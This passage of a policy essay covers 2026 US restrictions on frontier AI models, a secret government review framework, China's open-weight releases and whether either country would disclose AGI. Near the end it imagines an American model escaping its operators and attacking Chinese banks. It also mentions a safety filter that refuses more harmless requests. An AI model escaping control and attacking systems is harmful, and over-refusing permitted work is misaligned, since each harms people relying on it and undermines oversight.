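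Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the government has not published its own evidence. But if the tests were sound, the directive didn't stop foreigners from doing anything described in the Amazon report, since they could already do it with a Chinese model.

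On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models and computing power for joint research.

While those controls were still in force, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, and about 20 companies got access on June 26 with the government's approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's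 *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said only that the company had shared the partners' names with the government. It also objected to making such arrangements the norm, arguing that they kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems.

The wide release came about two weeks later. According to Fortune (2026), Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks, but he did not describe them. OpenAI called its restriction voluntary, but the government had just forced a competitor to switch off its best models, which must have made the request harder to refuse.

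### The secret rules

The government did not classify Fable 5, Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6. Their existence was public, and their makers described what the models could do but chose to keep the weights and methods private. The directive and the request restricted who could use the models. The government kept its own tests secret and, from August, most of the rules for access.

Officials finished the voluntary framework that the order called for by August 1. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and the threshold were classified, while the framework itself was unclassified but not public. Officials showed the final text to selected companies in early August but did not let them scan or photograph it, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, so those companies have had to work partly from memory. Companies outside the briefing may not volunteer for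 a review they know little about, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that these companies include most open-source developers, and reports that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wants the text published.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act. It then sued over what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. In September the government released 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", the AI critic Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

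On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, withheld all 30 remaining records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the official list of these records, which includes a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated July 31. The office cited three exemptions for withholding the framework, including one for properly classified information.

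That is hard to reconcile with the August description of the framework as unclassified. The description may have been wrong, or the document may contain classified passages, though the office said it could not release any part of it. Officials may also have classified the text later, which the 2009 order allows under strict conditions even after someone has requested a record. In any case, ordinary classification rules easily cover this document because the government wrote it.

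There is a reasonable case for hiding the tests, because developers who knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, told Axios that laboratories might try to game the benchmarks. That risk is a weaker reason to hide the rules on who becomes a trusted partner, how long a review may take and how a company can challenge a decision. RUSI contrasts the American order with the European Union's AI Act, which gives regulators access to models under published legal powers. If Congress made the American reviews compulsory, a secret threshold would also be hard to reconcile with the clear standards that Mark and Scher think a court would demand.

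### The split among Trump's allies

Officials who favour restrictions see the strongest models as both valuable and dangerous. The order treats AI as a strategic asset and a new means of attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In these officials' view, limiting access to a model for a few weeks gives hospitals, banks and power companies time to fix weaknesses before attackers can use the same model to find them.

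Sacks thinks this approach puts the wider contest with China at risk. After the government's request to OpenAI, he wrote that Trump had been right a year earlier to seek victory through innovation, and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril", as Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reported. In March he had endorsed Andreessen's account of the Biden administration's plans, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy group. By the end of June, the administration Sacks had served had done more to restrict access to AI models than Biden's officials had actually done, by Andreessen's account.

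Other critics were more worried about unpredictability. The investor Mark Pincus told Axios that he supported clear regulation but that it was "hard to build when there's a moving target". Anthropic had just been subject to government intervention itself, but it still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with a transparent process.

The interruptions have been short so far: 19 days for Fable 5 and about two weeks for GPT-5.6. Delays that short would do little harm to a lead of many months. But Axios also reported two security evaluations in which Chinese systems matched the best American models on cybersecurity. If that is right, Sacks's objection is stronger, because the United States has no lead in that field and foreign attackers can use a Chinese model while American defenders wait.

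## Would China or the United States disclose a breakthrough?

In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1 and a technical paper explaining how it had trained the model. Other strong open-weight Chinese models followed, including DeepSeek's V4, Zhipu (Z.ai)'s GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. OpenAI and Anthropic kept the weights of their best models private throughout this period. These practices suggest but do not establish that a Chinese laboratory that built AGI would share it publicly and that an American one would not.

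Neither government is known to have faced a choice about whether to disclose an AGI breakthrough, so any answer is an inference from how laboratories behave now, what rules they work under, and what each side would gain or lose.

### Why Chinese laboratories publish their weights

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, gives mostly practical reasons for open release. R1 showed that China was not as far behind as most foreigners, and probably many Chinese officials, had thought. Free downloads put Chinese models into products around the world, and some of those users may later buy Chinese cloud services. The attention also helps start-ups find investors and staff. Chips are also scarce, and a laboratory that serves millions of users has to use chips it would rather use to train its next model. People who download the weights run them on their own hardware.

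The Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China see a deliberate state strategy instead. In a November 2026 report, they point out that China's cabinet, the State Council, ordered the construction of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also quote researchers at a state academy who described the approach as combining cheap technology exports with close ties to a Chinese ecosystem, so that users depend on it. State funds and subsidised computing help the developers bear heavy losses.

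Public evidence shows that the Chinese government supports open models and hopes to gain influence from them. It doesn't show that officials planned each release, though the report also has a classified annex. Meinhardt and Nong (2025) say in *Beyond DeepSeek* that the state contributed substantially to the success of open models but was not the only cause, and that its support is not guaranteed to last.

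Who is right may not matter much for disclosure, because the openness could end in either case. A government that wants foreign companies to depend on its models can raise the price or cut off new versions once they do. The House chairs report that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. A company that publishes its weights because it lacks chips will have less reason to do so once it has enough chips to sell access itself.

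### How much the open releases predict

Kimi K3 came third among model families on several composite benchmarks, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the consultancy AKE Group. Moonshot helped its Chinese competitors and many foreign companies by publishing the model, but gave the two American leaders little they lacked. By contrast, a laboratory that published the weights of the first AGI would give up its whole lead.

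A government that intended to hide AGI would therefore still have good reasons to let its companies publish weaker models. Suppose an observer starts out thinking it equally likely that China would disclose AGI and that it would hide it. If a China that would disclose has a 95% chance of allowing today's open releases, and a China that would hide has an 80% chance, then seeing the releases should raise the observer's estimate of disclosure only slightly:

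(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.54

These numbers are invented, but the change stays small as long as both kinds of government would allow the releases.

A better test came in September 2026. Two months earlier, *China's Mythos Moment*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, had described three possible outcomes when a Chinese laboratory matched Claude Mythos, the model Anthropic restricted in April because of its hacking ability. The laboratory might publish the weights as usual, or give ministries and important companies access long before the public. Or the government might keep the full model for itself and allow only a weakened version to be released. Four of the newsletter's writers gave odds that average about 33% for open release, 45% for staged access and 22% for secrecy. Irene Zhang was the exception, giving secrecy 45%.

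What followed looks most like the open release. The House chairs write that an American developer tested Zhipu's newest open-weight model in September and found that it could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, the April version. Five months earlier, an American company had considered such abilities too dangerous for general release.

This release is the strongest evidence that China would remain open, but Anthropic had released Mythos 5 by then, so Zhipu was probably not giving up a world lead. The release also doesn't rule out ChinaTalk's secret scenario, in which the public gets a model too, because outsiders would see much the same thing if the government had a stronger version of Zhipu's model.

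Published weights also reveal nothing about a laboratory's next model, and little about how it made the current one. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of an index that grades AI developers on openness, gave DeepSeek zero for disclosing how it acquires its data. *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* (Chang and Hsiao, September 2025) relayed a report, based on unnamed sources, that the company had tested its models for serious risks to public safety and kept the results private. If the report is correct, DeepSeek published its models' weights but withheld what it knew about their most dangerous abilities.

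### China's tighter controls

Some of China's recent controls apply to people and companies rather than models. Beijing extended its travel curbs to top AI staff at private firms, which helps protect methods. In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. In June the government tightened its rules on overseas deals that involve Chinese technology or data.

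The same story, from July 8, reported that officials had spent the past month discussing limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones. The Ministry of Commerce led the meetings, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu took part. One source said officials had talked about making leaks of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law. Two sources said the limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would take effect.

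In May a group of Chinese legal experts proposed barring the most sensitive models from public release or restricting them to domestic use. The second option would provide much less secrecy. If thousands of Chinese companies could use a model, its existence would not stay secret for long, even if foreigners had no access.

On July 17, nine days after the Reuters story, Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness". Webster concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness with security, although some observers took the remark as a decision in favour of open weights. Webster points out that the next of Xi's four principles was about security and control, and that the speech closed with a call to guard against losing control of AI. The phrase about openness also dates back to a 2017 plan, written before today's language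 models existed.

He also infers that officials did not consider V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, since they could have stopped the releases. But the releases might instead reflect a lack of scrutiny, because one of the ChinaTalk writers observed that the government did not appear to check new models for hacking or biological capabilities at all. Mark Witzke, a researcher on US-China technology policy, told Shen (2026, *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy*) that he expects China may eventually judge such models too dangerous to publish.

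On October 16 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for other open-source exports.

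The exemption protects existing downloads, but it would do less to protect a breakthrough model, because a new model is not public until its developer releases it. If the final rules treat a first release as an export, officials could refuse the application before the model became public. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, a 2026 Straits Times commentary on the draft, similarly argues that Beijing is not stopping the flow of open models but is making clear that it can.

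DeepSeek then added its own rules in a policy published on December 3, which requires the company to approve a model's open weights separately from its use on DeepSeek's website. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek compares each new model with the best open-weight model and the best closed models in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. If the model is weaker than the best open one in an area, DeepSeek can release it under standard procedures. If it matches or beats the best open model, DeepSeek must test it without the safety filters that run on its servers, reduce the risks it finds, and get approval from an ethics committee. If it also matches the best closed models, DeepSeek can publish the weights only after documenting a sufficient safety margin.

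AGI would almost certainly fall into the strictest tier of DeepSeek's risk management policy. The policy concerns safety rather than state secrecy, and DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights, but the policy gives the company a routine way to withhold its best model. The committee's members come mostly from DeepSeek's own teams, and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes the written record for the top tier as internal. DeepSeek will explain its reasons when it publishes a model, but it would give no such explanation for a model it neither published nor put on its website, so outsiders might never learn that the model exists.

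### Whether Beijing is pursuing AGI

How the Chinese government would react to a breakthrough depends partly on whether it wants AGI in particular. As the first section noted, a China specialist told Congress that it does not. Johnson (2025) argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* that it does. He cites a Beijing institute for general AI that two ministries helped set up in 2020, local AGI programmes in several provinces, and Xi's April 2025 instruction to the Politburo to seize the advantage in AI. He also cites an August 2025 national plan to spread AI through the economy, with targets up to 2035.

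Johnson shows that the Chinese state takes advanced AI seriously, but the link to AGI is often his own inference. He writes that a 2018 speech by Xi assumed AGI ambitions without using the term, and that the 2025 plan "effectively" made applied AGI a national benchmark.

The Chinese term for AGI can also mean merely general-purpose AI, which adds to the confusion. The Politburo used the term in spring 2023, and a few months later an article in the party newspaper People's Daily explained it as AI that can do several kinds of task, according to a staged debate that ChinaTalk published in 2025. When the industry ministry funded projects under that heading, it wanted data centres with 1,024 AI chips, about a hundredth of the size of the largest American clusters then planned or under construction. ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic in the debate had the better case, but warned that this assessment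 reflected the situation in early 2025. Xi's call in July 2026 to guard against loss of control suggests that China's leaders now take very powerful AI more seriously.

The laboratories are much more open about their aims. DeepSeek describes itself as a team "dedicated to exploring AGI", and Moonshot's chief executive has called AGI the only meaningful goal for the next ten years. A Chinese breakthrough would therefore most likely come from a private company whose founder wants the credit. If officials were unprepared, the founder might announce it before they understood it. They could step in before the announcement if they had been following the company's unreleased models, as the July talks suggest they want to.

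### What American companies hold back

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that the two U.S. companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Some employees want to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The report fits Kokotajlo's concern about hidden capabilities, but it also shows how hard it is to hide that such models exist, since employees talked to a reporter and the companies responded.

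Anthropic has been more successful at hiding its methods. It gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to internal data on how much AI was speeding up its research. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The public learned that research had sped up, but didn't learn enough to reproduce the speedup or fully check METR's estimate.

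Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public, by contrast, favors disclosure. In an amended securities filing on November 10, the company told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. A company that sells shares in the United States has to disclose facts that would matter to investors, and few facts would matter more than AGI. Such a company also has a commercial reason to make its progress sound impressive.

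This pressure has limits. American law does not require a company to announce every discovery immediately, so a laboratory could probably stay silent for some months between filings. Securities regulations also bar companies from including classified information in a registration statement. If the government classified a model built under one of its contracts, investors might not learn of it.

Companies sometimes also disclose setbacks. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that OpenAI announced in November that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic delayed the start of its next big training run from November to January. Both disclosures gave rivals information about the companies' schedules.

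### Reasons to announce and reasons to hide

Zhang cites China's secret development of its first atomic bomb as a reason to expect a secret AI project. But China announced its first nuclear test on the day it took place, October 16, 1964, and promised never to use the bomb first. Its leaders had kept the methods secret but wanted the world to know about the result. The Soviet Union, by contrast, said nothing about its first test, in 1949, until President Truman revealed it after American aircraft had picked up the fallout.

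Training an AI model is easier to hide than a nuclear test, so the first country with AGI would have more choice about when to announce it. Deterrence would give either government a reason to do so. Prestige would probably matter more to Beijing, because the world already expects the United States to lead, whereas a Chinese AGI would show that American chip controls had failed. American companies depend more on private investors, who would want to hear the news, while state funds could support a Chinese company that stayed silent.

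The main reason for hiding AGI is to protect the lead, but the news alone would help some rivals more than others. In the second section's worked example, the news shortened the lead by less than a month against a rival already at full effort, and by four and a half months against a half-hearted one. American companies are already racing, so China might lose little by announcing AGI as long as it kept the weights and methods private. The United States could lose more if Chinese leaders still have doubts about AGI. In that case, China would have less reason than the United States to hide the existence of AGI, which is the reverse of the usual picture.

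Fear of sabotage could lead either country to conceal a breakthrough or to disclose it. An announcement gives a rival a target. But if the rival already suspects a secret project, explaining what the system can do and what its owner will not use it for might reassure the rival, although such promises would be hard to check.

China would probably find it easier than the United States to keep a breakthrough secret. ChinaTalk notes that nobody outside the country has a confident estimate of its AI computing power, and that satellite pictures of a data centre don't show which chips are inside or how heavily they are used. So many Chinese companies train models that a secret project could go unnoticed among them. Staff would be harder to hide, because China's best AI researchers form a small circle, many have worked abroad, and colleagues would notice if several disappeared at once. An American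 project would have the same problem, and would also face a freer press and, if a publicly traded company ran it, regular filings. An American AGI would therefore probably become public knowledge within months, whether or not the government wanted it to, while a Chinese one might stay secret for longer.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The channel could reveal a secret system if something went wrong. Suppose an American model escaped its operators and began breaking into Chinese banks. The United States would have a strong reason to warn China that the attack was not deliberate, and the warning would reveal that the United States had a model capable of the attack.

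The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that risked detonating a nuclear weapon. Neither had to say how many weapons it had or how they worked.

An AGI that did what its owners wanted would not count as an incident, so neither government would have a reason to report it through the channel. In the dialogue, officials could ask about a rumoured system, but the other side could refuse to answer or lie. A lack of incident reports would be weak evidence that the other country had no AGI, since an AGI that had caused no accidents would not be reported either.
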